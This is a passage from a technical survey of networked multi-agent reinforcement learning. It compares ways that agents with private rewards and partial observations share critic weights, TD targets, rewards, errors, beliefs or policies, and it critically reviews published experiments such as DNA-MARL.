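$$\bar w_{\text{new}} = \bar w + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i \big[r^i + \gamma\phi(o'^i)^\top \bar w - \phi(o^i)^\top \bar w\big]\phi(o^i).$$

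When all agents see the same state, the last factor is the same in every term, and the sum reduces to a TD step on the team-average reward. Here that factor differs between agents, so each reward is paired with the observation of the agent that earned it. The formula is the update a single learner would make from a batch of $N$ separate experiences. Parameter averaging therefore pools the agents' samples, and the agents learn an individual value.

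For a one-step task with one table entry per observation, the two kinds of averaging have simple limits. Let $d^i(o)$ be how often agent $i$ observes $o$. Parameter averaging and target averaging lead to, respectively,

$$\frac{\sum_i d^i(o)\,\mathbb{E}[r^i \mid o^i = o]}{\sum_i d^i(o)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1N\sum_j r^j \,\Big|\, o^i = o\Big].$$

The left-hand expression is the return an agent typically gets for itself after observing $o$, and the right-hand one is the return the whole team gets when agent $i$ observes $o$. For a router with a long queue, parameter averaging estimates the return such a router usually gets for itself, while target averaging estimates the whole network's return when this particular router's queue is long. Only the second estimate gives the router a reason to send its packets by a longer route to help others.

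Some results from centralised training indicate that this second estimate is a good one to learn from. In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) analyzed agents that all receive the team's reward, but where each agent's critic uses only that agent's history of observations and actions. They proved that each critic converges to the team's expected return given that history, averaged over what the other agents might have observed and done, and that after convergence it gives the agent's policy the same expected update as a central critic that uses every agent's history. The central critic's extra information averages out because the agent cannot use it when it acts.

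Policy updates from a central critic are also at least as noisy as those from local critics. In an example by Lyu and colleagues, one agent chooses cereal or pickles for breakfast and the other chooses milk or vodka. Cereal earns 3 with milk and 0 with vodka. If the second agent chooses at random, a local critic always assigns cereal a value of 1.5, while a central critic assigns it 3 or 0 depending on the drink. However, local critics have to learn from noisier targets. In most of Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the two performed about equally well, and in several navigation tasks the local critics were more reliable. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proved that critics based on the true state can introduce bias when the agents act on partial observations.

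*TANDEM* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a common target helps a local critic. It trains a critic on local information towards a target that a central critic computes. In a sampling task with noisy observations, the local critic explained 77% of the variance in returns with the shared target and 63% without it. In a wildfire task, the figures were 78% and 75%. The shared target made no difference in two control tasks where the agents already had all the relevant information. Networked agents have no central critic, so they can only approximate such a target by averaging.

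Target averaging also differs slightly from the case that Lyu and colleagues analyzed, because it averages the agents' forecasts along with their rewards. Suppose that only router A can see whether a link works, that the link works half the time, and that the team will later earn 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. Just before the reward arrives, A's forecast is 1 or 0, while B's is always 0.5. Ignoring discounting, the averaged target for the step before is 0.75 or 0.25, although A knows the outcome. One step earlier, it is 0.625 or 0.375. Each step back halves the effect of A's private knowledge on the target, because B's forecast stays at 0.5. The problem shrinks if the target includes several steps of real rewards before the forecast, and it disappears if the agents average only their rewards.

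The rule that parameter averaging cannot estimate the team value under partial observability has exceptions. In *Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Settings under Partially Observable Environments* (2025), the agents' averaged critic weights stay close to those they would learn with full observability, provided the state changes slowly enough for the agents to gather information about it. The rule also applies less strongly when all agents receive the same reward, because there are no private rewards to combine.

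### DNA-MARL step by step

Varela, Sardinha and Melo built target averaging into a method called DNA-MARL, short for "double networked averaging". It is designed for agents with private rewards and partial observations, which exchange messages only during training. The method has an actor-critic version.

1. It plays through an episode without sending any messages and records its own observations, actions and rewards.
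2. For every recorded time step, it computes a TD target $y^i_t = r^i_{t+1} + \gamma V(o^i_{t+1}; \omega^i_-)$. The weights $\omega^i_-$ are a slowly changing copy of its critic's weights, which keeps the targets stable.
3. It takes part in $K$ consensus steps on the targets, $y^i_t \leftarrow \sum_j W_{ij}\, y^j_t$, and ends with an averaged target $\bar y^i_t$ for every time step.
4. It adjusts its critic to bring $V(o^i_t; \omega^i)$ closer to $\bar y^i_t$.
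5. It adjusts its actor, making action $a^i_t$ more likely if $\bar y^i_t - V(o^i_t; \omega^i)$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.
6. Every $I$ episodes, it also averages its critic's weights and its actor's weights with those of its neighbours, again for $K$ rounds.

The averaged target brings the other agents' rewards into both the critic and the actor, so the agents don't need to observe one another's actions or use the model of the team's reward that Zhang and colleagues added to their $V$ version. Because a target is a single number per time step, agents with different sensors, actions or neural networks can average their targets. They must only agree on which time step each number belongs to, so Varela and colleagues assume that all agents act synchronously.

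Averaging the weights in the last step also requires the critics to have the same kind of observations and the actors the same kind of actions. It has a different purpose, which is to pool the agents' experience so that they learn faster. Averaging the actors imitates parameter sharing, a common technique in centralised training in which all agents use one policy network.

In the experiments, each communication round used a single link, drawn at random, and the two agents it joined replaced their numbers with the mean of the two. With three agents, each round halves the expected squared disagreement. The five rounds used in the actor-critic version therefore remove about 97% of it, but an agent's target is still typically about a sixth as far from the mean as it was at the start.

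The agents never transmit their observations, but in the first round each agent sends its neighbours its unmixed target, which combines rewards with a forecast. This protects the reward better than sending it openly, but does not guarantee privacy.

### Results on foraging and pursuit tasks

Varela and colleagues tested the method on two groups of tasks. In Level-Based Foraging, agents move on a grid and collect fruit. Each agent and each fruit has a level, and a group can collect a fruit only if its members' levels add up to at least the fruit's level. An agent sees only two squares in each direction, and only the agents that collect a fruit earn a reward. The Easy version has three agents and three fruits on a 10 × 10 grid. Medium has four agents and Hard has three, both with five fruits on a 15 × 15 grid.

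The other group is particle tasks, in which agents move about a plane. In Adversary, two teammates protect a landmark from an opponent. In Spread, three agents must reach three landmarks without colliding. In Tag, three predators chase a faster prey that follows a fixed, pretrained policy, and only the predator that catches it earns the ten-point reward. The authors modified all three tasks so that each agent sees only part of the scene and receives its own reward.

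They compared DNA-MARL with three methods built on the same actor-critic algorithm, A2C. The first was independent learning. The second was critic-parameter averaging, based on the $V$ version of Zhang and colleagues with its reward model. The third was centralised training, in which the critic saw all the observations and the team's reward, and the agents shared parameters. They trained each method for 20 million time steps, or 40 million for Tag, and ran 100 test episodes at each of 41 checkpoints. They reported each method's best checkpoint, averaged over ten random seeds. Higher scores are better in every column.

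| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Adversary | Spread | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 16.30 | −94.39 | 19.10 |
| Critic-parameter averaging | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 16.46 | −93.49 | 19.63 |
| DNA-MARL | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 17.68 | −91.96 | 26.09 |
| Centralised training | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 17.39 | −92.19 | 26.63 |

DNA-MARL beat independent learning on all six tasks. It closed 93% of the gap between independent and centralised learning on Tag, seven eighths of it on Hard, and a little over half on Easy. Centralised training was clearly better than DNA-MARL on Easy, where their 95% bootstrap intervals do not overlap. On Adversary and Spread, DNA-MARL had a slightly higher mean than centralised training, but the intervals overlap widely.

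Parameter averaging had lower means than independent learning on all three foraging tasks. The intervals overlap on Medium and Hard but not on Easy, where they are 0.82–0.84 for parameter averaging and 0.87–0.90 for independent learning. On the particle tasks, parameter averaging had slightly higher means, but the differences are within the uncertainty. On Tag, for example, its interval of 18.5–20.7 lies inside the interval for independent learning, 17.4–21.0. These results fit the analysis above, in which parameter averaging under partial observability pools samples but gives agents no information about what the others earn.

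### How fair the comparison was

Varela and colleagues implemented the parameter-averaging baseline themselves, with settings that did not favour it. Their appendix reports that they tried 18 combinations of the number of rounds, the interval between parameter averages and the number of links for DNA-MARL. The baseline used the settings this search selected: five rounds over single random links, once every ten episodes. Zhang and colleagues had their agents average at every time step. Neural critics are sensitive to disagreement, so averaging this seldom may have lowered the baseline's performance.

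The methods also used different neural networks on the particle tasks. DNA-MARL and centralised training used recurrent networks, which can retain information from earlier observations, while independent learning and parameter averaging used networks without memory. Memory can be a considerable advantage under partial observability, so some of the 7-point gain on Tag may come from the network type. The foraging comparison doesn't have this problem, because all three decentralised methods used recurrent networks with 64 hidden units and the same learning rate.

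Reporting the best checkpoint adds further uncertainty because it favours methods whose scores fluctuate, counting a lucky peak and ignoring a later collapse. The significance test compares single observations drawn from each method's results, so it is unlikely to detect any but large differences. The test found no significant difference between DNA-MARL and centralised training on five of the six tasks, but this does not show that they were equally good.

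Two other groups independently implemented critic-parameter averaging, and neither found a consistent benefit. Chu, Chinchali and Katti (2020), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control*, trained agents that each saw only their own neighbourhood to control traffic lights and platoons of vehicles. The score is the negative of a cost, so closer to zero is better.

| Task | Independent learning | Critic-parameter averaging |
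|---|---|---|
| 25 traffic lights on a regular grid | −160.2 | −187.5 |
| 28 intersections in Monaco | −369.7 | −528.9 |
| Eight vehicles catching up | −261.7 | −419.7 |
| Eight vehicles slowing down | −2,209 | −1,038 |

Costs were 17% to 60% higher with parameter averaging on three of the four tasks, and less than half as high on the fourth. The vehicle results are noisy because a single collision adds a large penalty. Chu and colleagues gave all agents access to one another's rewards during training, with less weight on distant rewards where that helped. Their experiment therefore tests the effect of merging critics that serve different places, not whether parameter averaging can combine private rewards. Intersections with different layouts and traffic may need different critics, and averaging makes those critics more alike.

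Bolliger and colleagues also used a shared reward, in a version of Spread with two to ten agents. They built on MADDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions. Agents that averaged critic weights learned as fast as agents that did not communicate, but did not reach higher scores. With ten agents, replacing the weights with their average made learning unstable. A gentler version that only penalised differences between neighbouring critics remained stable. This was a weak test, because even the original centralised method learned effective policies only with two or three agents.

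### Separating target averaging from policy averaging

DNA-MARL differs from the parameter-averaging baseline by averaging both the targets and the actors' weights. Varela and colleagues separated the effects of these two changes with an ablation, an experiment that removes or adds parts of a method to see what each contributes. They compared a version that averaged only critic weights, a version that also averaged targets, and the full method, which averaged actor weights as well. These are all versions of one method, so differences in network type should matter less than in the main comparison.

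Target averaging raised the return on Hard foraging and raised it substantially on Tag. The full method, DNA-MARL, also averages the actors. Varela and colleagues report the other four tasks in the appendix. Target averaging improved the results on Easy foraging and Spread, but not on Medium or Adversary, and the full method gave an improvement on three of the four. So target averaging helped on four of the six tasks, and averaging the actors contributed part of DNA-MARL's advantage.

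Tag is the clearest example of why the target should matter. Only the predator that makes the catch earns points, so an independent learner has no reason to block the prey's escape for another predator. With averaged targets, each of the three predators records about a third of the ten points, whichever of them makes the catch, so cutting off the prey raises a predator's own estimate. Averaging targets is often less necessary in Foraging, because an agent that helps to load a fruit earns a reward itself.

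The ablation used only five seeds. The interval for each version came from resampling 25 scores, five from each run, taken at the best checkpoint and the two checkpoints on each side of it. Scores from neighbouring checkpoints of one run resemble each other, so these intervals are narrower than five runs justify. All three versions also averaged critic weights, so the experiment does not show whether target averaging would do as well without any parameter averaging, or how much policy averaging would achieve on its own.

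The results of Lyu and colleagues plausibly explain why the full method comes close to centralised training. If a local critic trained on the team's return gives the same expected policy update as a central one, the centralised method's extra observations should help little. But the proof assumes converged critics and an exact team reward, while DNA-MARL's neural critics keep changing and its agents have only partly mixed their targets. Varela and colleagues support the method with experiments, not a convergence proof. Their claim that agents cannot obtain the team value by averaging the weights of nonlinear critics is too strong, because agents can do so with full observability, a common initialisation and frequent averaging.

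### The Q-learning version

Target averaging also works with Q-learning. Each agent computes the target

$$y^i_t = r^i_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o^i_{t+1}, a'; \theta^i_-),$$

where the maximum runs over its own actions. The agents average these targets for $K$ rounds, and each then fits $Q(o^i_t, a^i_t; \theta^i)$ to its averaged target. Periodically they average the weights of their $Q$-networks. Here parameter averaging is also policy averaging, because an agent's $Q$-values determine its actions.

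This version learns off-policy, reusing stored experience from earlier policies, while the actor-critic version learns only from current behaviour. Varela and colleagues compared the off-policy version with independent Q-learning and with value decomposition networks, a centralised method that learns a team value as the sum of one $Q$-function per agent. In *Distributed Value Decomposition Networks with Networked Agents*, Varela, Sardinha and Melo (2025) later adapted value decomposition networks to networked agents, which average TD errors instead of targets.

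| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Adversary | Spread | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 13.61 | −92.69 | 15.54 |
| DNA-MARL with Q-learning | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 12.51 | −93.06 | 15.77 |
| Value decomposition (centralised) | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 9.64 | −94.77 | 23.27 |

On foraging, DNA-MARL again came between independent and centralised learning. On the particle tasks, it lost its advantage over independent Q-learning, which had a higher mean on Adversary and Spread, although the differences were within the uncertainty. On Tag, the two were practically equal and far behind the centralised method, whereas the actor-critic version had almost matched its centralised counterpart.

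Even the foraging gains did not come from target averaging, which lowered the foraging scores when Varela and colleagues added it to parameter averaging in the appendix's ablation. It made little difference on the particle tasks. They suggest that in foraging the best policy is for each agent to walk to the nearest fruit and try to load it, regardless of the others. If so, a team target mostly adds noise, because it makes an agent's estimates vary with rewards that its actions did not affect. Pooling samples would still help, because all the agents need the same skill. Part of the gain may also come from the network, which had twice as many hidden units as the one used for independent Q-learning on foraging.

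The Q-learning version used one round of averaging, while the actor-critic version used five. With three agents and a single link, two agents average their targets and the third keeps its own, so no predator in Tag could learn from all three rewards at once. Independent learning still scored higher in Adversary, and weak mixing cannot be the cause there if only the two teammates exchange targets, because a single round gives them the exact mean. Old experience is another possible cause. Stored rewards reflect what the teammates did when the agents recorded them, and the teammates' policies may have changed since. An averaged target includes more of these rewards.

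## Exchanging rewards, errors, beliefs or policies instead of critics

With target averaging, each agent sends one number per time step, whereas averaging critics can mean sending thousands of weights. Agents can also exchange raw rewards, TD errors, or richer information such as their beliefs about a hidden state. These options differ in message size, what each agent must observe, what the agents end up agreeing on, and what each agent reveals about itself.

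### Exchanging rewards on a shared wireless channel

In wireless random access, several devices use one channel without a scheduler to tell them when to transmit. If two transmit at once, their packets collide and both must try again. Oh, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-based Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Random Access Network Optimization*, modelled each device as an agent that waits or transmits when the channel is free. Its private reward is

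$$r^i = -(\ell^i + q^i),$$

where $\ell^i$ is the scaled time since its last successful transmission and $q^i$ is the fraction of its packet buffer that is full. An independent learner therefore has a reason to crowd out the others.

Each device observes whether the channel is busy and how long ago every device last transmitted successfully, which it works out by listening for acknowledgements. Its actor and critic also receive its last four observations and actions. Before each learning step, the devices average their rewards with their neighbours for three rounds, and each device uses the result in the TD error that updates its critic and actor. The devices never exchange critics, so each critic learns the team value from its own device's observations. Because the devices do not average their forecasts, they avoid diluting private knowledge, which target averaging can do.

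Oh and colleagues simulated four devices and averaged the results over 20 runs. They compared reward exchange with centralised training and with three rules that involve no learning: transmitting with a fixed probability, waiting a random time drawn from a fixed window, and doubling that window after each collision. The gap in the last column is the difference between the best and worst devices' throughput, divided by the best.

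| Method | Throughput (Mbps) | Collisions | Delay (ms) | Throughput gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probability | 39.8 | 5.90 | 1.18 | 0.64 |
| Doubling window | 45.6 | 4.54 | 1.24 | 0.77 |
| Fixed window | 50.0 | 1.54 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Reward exchange | 57.7 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Centralised training | 58.1 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.14 |

Reward exchange matched centralised training within the noise and learned sooner, probably because the central critic had many more inputs. The experiment had no independent learners, so it does not show how much the exchange contributed. It may have contributed little, because each device already receives the others' waiting times and lacks only their queue lengths to calculate the team-average reward.

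### What reward exchange costs and reveals

By Oh and colleagues' formula, a central critic for these four devices would have to collect 100 numbers per learning step. If each device has two links, three rounds of reward averaging require sending 24. Averaging critics would require sending far more, because each critic has over 50,000 weights. But this comparison overstates the advantage of reward exchange. Oh and colleagues left the nonlinear units out of the critic to fit their theory, so it computes a linear function of its 29 inputs, which an ordinary linear critic could represent with 30 weights.

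Reward exchange needs more rounds than critic exchange, so which method sends fewer numbers depends on the critic's size. It needs more rounds because the agents never average their critics, so any error left in the averaged reward feeds into the critics and nothing later brings them back together. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, Oh and colleagues estimate that reaching an error of $\epsilon$ requires sending about $1/\epsilon^2$ numbers with reward exchange and $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ with critics of $d$ weights. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $d = 1{,}000$, that is 100 numbers against about 2,300. With 30 weights, critic exchange needs about 70.

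Sending rewards is also less private than sending weights or targets. In the first round, a device's neighbours receive its exact reward. They already know $\ell^i$ from the acknowledgements, so they can subtract it to find how full the device's buffer is.

### Does reward exchange lose any performance?

*Foundation Model-Aided Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Random Access Network Optimization* (Zhang et al., 2026) keeps the reward exchange and extends the theory to nonlinear critics. It splits each critic into two parts. Before reinforcement learning starts, a large network trains on over 100,000 samples without rewards to predict the next state, and its weights then stay fixed. During reinforcement learning, each device trains only a small network that turns the large network's output into a value.

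They proved a bound on the optimality gap, which is the difference between the return of the best policies and that of the learned ones. With $N$ devices and $G$ rounds of averaging, imperfect reward averaging contributes a term of order

$$N^{3/2}\,(1 - v^{N-1})^G,$$

where $v$ is a lower limit on the nonzero weights in the mixing matrix. Oh and colleagues point out that this term has the same order as the one for methods that exchange whole critics and TD errors.

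The claim compares upper bounds on one source of error, so it does not establish that the two approaches earn equal returns. The bound is also very loose. On a ring of four devices with weights of one third, three rounds reduce the disagreement to at most 1/27 of its starting size, but the factor $(1 - v^{N-1})^G$ is still 0.89. More communication would not reduce the other terms in the bound, which depend on the critic's size and the quality of its pretraining.

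In simulations with four devices, the pretrained method converged at least 55% faster than both critic exchange and reward exchange without pretraining. This held for three objectives: keeping the longest delay short, maximizing the total data rate, and raising the lowest device's rate. The advantage over reward exchange alone must come from pretraining. The version without pretraining took 335 to 380 seconds to reach 95% of its best performance, depending on the objective, and the pretrained version took 104 to 159. Their final scores were close on two objectives, but on the third the pretrained version's mean rate was 11% lower. Oh and colleagues report final scores only for reward exchange with and without pretraining, so readers cannot tell from these scores whether exchanging rewards performs any worse than exchanging critics.

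### Relaying TD errors

Agents that cannot observe one another's states can keep their critics entirely private and exchange TD errors instead. In a method by Figura, Lin and colleagues (2022), each agent sees only its own state, action and reward, and trains its critic on these to estimate its individual value. The agents then combine their errors, because the mean of the individual errors is the team's error:

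$$\frac1N\sum_i \delta^i = \bar r + \gamma \bar V(s') - \bar V(s).$$

Each agent uses this mean to update its actor. Suppose router A picks its two routes equally often, and the critics predict 0.9 per step for A and 0.5 each for B and C. When A takes the short route, the errors are 0.1, −0.5 and −0.5, with a mean of −0.3. When it takes the longer route, the mean is +0.3. A team critic would give the same advantages, so A learns to take the longer route even though its own critic predicts only A's return.

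The agents compute the mean error by relaying individual errors, without a consensus step. For each recent time step, an agent keeps a list with one slot per agent and fills the empty slots from its neighbours' lists. If every error reaches every agent within $K$ steps, each agent computes the exact mean from its complete list and applies it to the action it took $K$ steps earlier. The mean stays exact despite lost or late packets as long as $K$ allows for them. With $N$ agents, each message contains $KN$ numbers. If the network has no loops, delays are fixed and no packets are lost, agents can pass on partial sums instead and send only $K$ numbers. For five agents in a line with $K = 4$, a message contains 20 numbers with full lists and 4 with partial sums.

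The full lists show the whole network every agent's TD errors, but not its states or rewards. Other routers could still notice that B's errors drop whenever A takes the short route. Partial sums hide more where several branches of the network meet.

Figura and colleagues proved that the actors converge to a local optimum of an approximate team return, assuming linear critics that learn faster than the actors. The return is approximate because each critic takes only its own agent's state as input, so it cannot account for the effect of the other agents' states, even when the errors are relayed perfectly.

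Figura and colleagues tested the method on five agents with two states and two actions each. Only the first agent received rewards, which rose with the number of agents in state 1 or choosing action 1. The agents that relayed errors learned to choose action 1. Independent learners and agents that combined errors only with their immediate neighbours did not reach the team optimum. If only the first agent learned and the others acted at random, the long-run reward would be 0.6 per step, compared with 1 when everyone chooses action 1. The test confirms the mechanism, but they designed the task so that most agents had no other reason to cooperate.

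### Distributed value decomposition

When all agents already receive the same team reward, they can still average TD errors to approximate centralised training. In centralised training, value decomposition networks add up the agents' $Q$-functions, so every agent's network learns from the sum of all the agents' TD errors. Varela and colleagues estimate this sum without a central computer. For each recorded time step, an agent sends its TD error to its neighbours, takes one consensus step, and multiplies the result by the number of agents, $N$.

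One mixing step can give a poor estimate of the summed error. If routers A, B and C have errors of 9, 3 and 0, the true sum is 12. With the mixing matrix from the earlier example, they hold 7, 4 and 1 after one step. Each router multiplies its value by three, so their estimates are 21, 12 and 3.

The agents approximately agree on the error in their combined forecast, but not on a value. Suppose two agents each receive a team reward of 1 in a one-step task, with forecasts of 3 and −1. Their errors are −2 and +2, so the joint error is zero and neither forecast changes, even though only their sum is correct. In principle the method could also combine private rewards, because the sum of the errors would then include the sum of the rewards. Varela and colleagues tested it only with a common reward.

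Agents with the same kinds of observations and actions can also use gradient tracking. Each agent averages two things with its neighbors, its network's weights and a running estimate of the team's gradient, and updates the estimate much as in the primal-dual method of Wai and colleagues. This adds two numbers per network weight to each message but lets the agents pool their experience.

Varela and colleagues compared both versions with independent Q-learning and centralised value decomposition. They used the foraging and particle tasks from their earlier work, now with a team reward, and four tasks in a robot simulator, where agents see one another's observations but not their actions. They ran the centralised method with separate networks to compare it with the plain version, and with one shared network to compare it with the gradient-tracking version. Higher scores are better.

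| Task | Independent | Error averaging | Centralised, separate | With gradient tracking | Centralised, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, Easy | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Foraging, Medium | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Foraging, Hard | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Adversary | 9.26 | 10.05 | 8.82 | 8.66 | 8.73 |
| Spread | −135.8 | −137.4 | −144.1 | −131.6 | −141.5 |
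| Tag | 23.0 | 31.4 | 18.3 | 16.0 | 23.2 |
| Arctic transport | −43.5 | −37.6 | −30.9 | −49.5 | −28.6 |
| Material transport | 12.8 | 18.1 | 21.8 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| Predator captures prey | 130.7 | 133.0 | 125.1 | 124.4 | 125.3 |
| Warehouse | 22.0 | 28.7 | 23.7 | 29.5 | 28.8 |

Error averaging matched or beat the centralised method on six of the ten tasks, but independent learning also beat the centralised method on four of those six. The clearest evidence that error averaging helps comes from the robot simulator, where it beat independent learning on all four tasks. On foraging it made almost no difference, and the gains came from gradient tracking. An ablation on two of these tasks fits this pattern, with gradient tracking the main source of improvement on Medium foraging and error averaging the main source on material transport.

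The large gain on Tag came from two predators learning to flee from the prey, which made it stand still while the third bumped into it repeatedly. The prey had never met such behaviour during training, so the score reflects a weakness in the opponent more than better teamwork. Varela and colleagues also tuned the settings of their methods but left the baselines at their defaults.

### Sharing beliefs along with critics

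Under partial observability, parameter averaging fails to combine private rewards because the agents describe the same moment differently. Agents could remove this obstacle by first agreeing on what the hidden state probably is. Kayaalp, Ghadieh and Sayed (2023), in *Policy Evaluation in Decentralized POMDPs with Belief Sharing*, have each agent maintain a belief, which is a list of probabilities with one entry for each possible state. An agent adjusts its previous belief $\eta^i$ for its new observation $o^i$, and then combines the result with its neighbours' beliefs:

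$$\psi^i(s) \propto L^i(o^i \mid s)^\beta\,\eta^i(s), \qquad \mu^i(s) \propto \prod_j \psi^j(s)^{W_{ij}}.$$

$L^i(o^i \mid s)$ is the probability of the observation if the state is $s$. The product is a weighted geometric average, and the exponent $\beta$ compensates for averaging, which weakens the evidence. Suppose that agents A and B initially consider a link equally likely to work or not. A's observation is four times as likely if the link works, and B's is twice as likely. Together, the observations imply odds of 8 to 1, but the geometric average of 4 and 2 is only 2.8. With $\beta = 2$, the agents average 16 and 4 instead, which gives 8.

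Each agent then acts and uses a model of the environment to compute its belief about the next state. It takes a TD step with its belief in place of the state, then averages its critic parameters with its neighbours. If all agents hold the same belief, their critics receive the same input, and parameter averaging again estimates the team value. Kayaalp and colleagues proved that the beliefs exactly match those of a central computer if every agent communicates with every other, all weights are equal, and $\beta$ equals the number of agents. For sparser networks, they bounded the difference between the agents' critics and those that centralised training would produce.

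This method needs much more prior knowledge than the others. Each agent must know how likely its observations are in every state, what its neighbours did, and how the state changes given those actions. If it has to work out this transition model itself, it also needs the other agents' policies. The messages are also larger. Kayaalp and colleagues tested the method with eight sensors tracking an evasive target on a 10 × 10 grid. Each sensor's belief has 100 entries and its critic has 100 weights, so it sends each neighbour 200 numbers per step, plus its action. Averaged over three runs, the squared TD error was comparable to that of a critic trained centrally on all the observations. The sensors only evaluated a fixed policy, so the experiment does not show whether belief sharing helps agents learn to act.

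Agents that share beliefs keep their raw observations private but still reveal the evidence in them. A neighbour with nearly the same previous belief can divide the shared belief by its own previous one to estimate how strongly the new observation supported each state.

### Averaging policies

Agents can also leave their critics private and average their actors. In principle, this too can combine private rewards if every agent keeps a copy of the joint policy, which covers everyone's actions. Suppose the copies have the same weights $\theta$ and each agent moves its copy in the direction that raises its own return $J^i$. The average copy then moves in the direction

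$$\frac1N\sum_i \nabla_\theta J^i = \nabla_\theta \bar J,$$

which raises the team's return $\bar J$. For router A's choice of route, A's own reward favours the short route by 0.2 per step, while B's and C's rewards each favour the longer one by 1. The average favours the longer route by 0.6, the same as the team's reward. B and C must observe A's action to learn how it affects them.

In 2019, Zhang and Zavlanos proposed an actor-critic method with policy consensus. Figura and colleagues group it with methods that require every agent to observe the global state and the joint action. The size of a joint policy also grows with the number of agents, and anyone who receives it can predict how the other agents will behave.

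Because each actor covers only one agent's actions, averaging individual actors pools experience among agents with similar tasks, as in DNA-MARL, but does not combine their rewards. Varela and colleagues report that Chen, Li and Zhang (2022) used consensus on network weights in this way to imitate parameter sharing, in settings where the agents' observations together reveal the full state.

### Critics limited to nearby agents

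All these methods try to account for every agent in the network, but often only nearby agents matter much. In that case, an agent can use a critic that depends only on the states and actions of agents within $k$ links. Figura and colleagues describe earlier methods of this kind, in which agents share critic values within that distance and each agent improves the return of its own neighbourhood.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, analyze networks in which an agent's next state depends only on its own action, its own state and its neighbours' states. Under a condition called exponential decay, changing everything more than $k$ links away changes agent $i$'s $Q$-value by at most

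$$c\,\rho^{k+1}, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1.$$

The error of a critic limited to $k$ links has the same order, so it shrinks geometrically as $k$ grows. With $\rho = 0.5$ and rewards of at most 1, $c$ is 2, and the limit on the change falls from 0.5 at $k = 1$ to 0.125 at $k = 3$ and 0.03 at $k = 5$. But on a line of agents with two states and two actions each, the critic's table needs 64 entries for $k = 1$, 16,384 for $k = 3$, and over four million for $k = 5$. A smaller approximate critic avoids this growth, but then a larger $k$ can increase the approximation error while reducing the error from ignoring distant agents.

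The known condition that guarantees exponential decay limits how much an agent's next state can change with its own state and action and with each neighbour's state. The sum of these effects must be at most $\rho$. Any router that cannot empty a full queue in one step violates this condition, because its next state depends too strongly on its current one. Decay may still occur, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

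Combining errors only with immediate neighbours also requires that distance in the communication network reflect how strongly agents influence one another. It failed in the five-agent test by Figura and colleagues because every agent affected the first agent's reward equally, although the agents communicated along a line. The shortcut would be more reasonable in a road or router network whose links follow the flow of traffic.

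### Which option suits which problem

The message sizes below are per link and per time step, for one round of averaging where the method uses rounds.

| What agents exchange | Message size | What each agent must observe | What the agents agree on | What they reveal | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic weights | One number per weight | Full state, and the joint action for a $Q$ critic | Team value | Reward, in some networks | Small critics, full observability |
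| TD targets | 1 | Own observations | Estimate of the team's return | Reward mixed with a forecast | Private rewards, partial observability |
| Rewards | 1 | Own observations | Team-average reward | Exact reward, to neighbours | Large critics, rewards that are not secret |
| TD errors, relayed | $KN$, or $K$ without loops | Own state | Exact mean TD error | Individual TD errors | Unreliable links, private states |
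| TD errors, averaged | 1, plus two per network weight with gradient tracking | Own observations | Estimate of the joint TD error | TD error, to neighbours | A common team reward |
| Beliefs and critic weights | One per state, plus one per weight | Own observations and neighbours' actions | Hidden state and team value | Evidence about the state | Few possible states, a known model |
| Joint policy weights | One per weight, for all agents' actors | Full state and joint action | Joint policy | Everyone's policy | Private critics, few agents |
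| Individual actor weights | One per weight | Own observations | One policy for all | Own policy | Similar agents with similar tasks |
| Critic values within $k$ links | Grows with the neighbourhood | States and actions within $k$ links | Nothing network-wide | States and actions, to nearby agents | Influence that fades with distance |

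## Choosing the weights, the number of rounds and the frequency of averaging

Most of these options rely on consensus steps, which can require many messages. A designer can reduce the number of messages by giving each agent fewer neighbours, running fewer rounds per exchange, or exchanging less often. Each of these changes leaves the agents further from agreement, by an amount that depends largely on the shape of the network.

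### How fast a network agrees

When the mixing matrix is symmetric, any disagreement among the agents is a mixture of patterns that a consensus step rescales without changing their shape. These patterns are the eigenvectors of the matrix, and the scaling factor of each is its eigenvalue. The pattern in which all agents hold the same number has eigenvalue 1. Let $\lambda$ be the second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value. It belongs to the disagreement that fades most slowly, so after $k$ rounds

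$$\|x(k) - \bar x\| \le \lambda^k\, \|x(0) - \bar x\|,$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean and the bars measure the agents' total distance from it. Cutting the distance to a fraction $\varepsilon$ takes at most $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\ln(1/\lambda)$ rounds, which is close to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\lambda)$ when $\lambda$ is near 1. For the line of three routers, $\lambda$ is 2/3, so a hundredfold cut takes 12 rounds.

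The weights affect $\lambda$, and they must also preserve the mean. The Metropolis rule achieves this with local knowledge only. If agent $i$ has $d_i$ neighbours, then

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \max(d_i, d_j)} \ \text{ for neighbours}, \qquad W_{ii} = 1 - \sum_{j \ne i} W_{ij}.$$

The two agents on a link compute the same weight, so the matrix is symmetric. Its rows sum to one, so its columns do too. For routers A, B and C, the rule gives exactly the matrix used in the earlier examples. According to Varela and colleagues, agents can find these weights in two rounds of communication, without knowing the graph or the number of agents. They count their neighbours in the first round and send those neighbours the count in the second.

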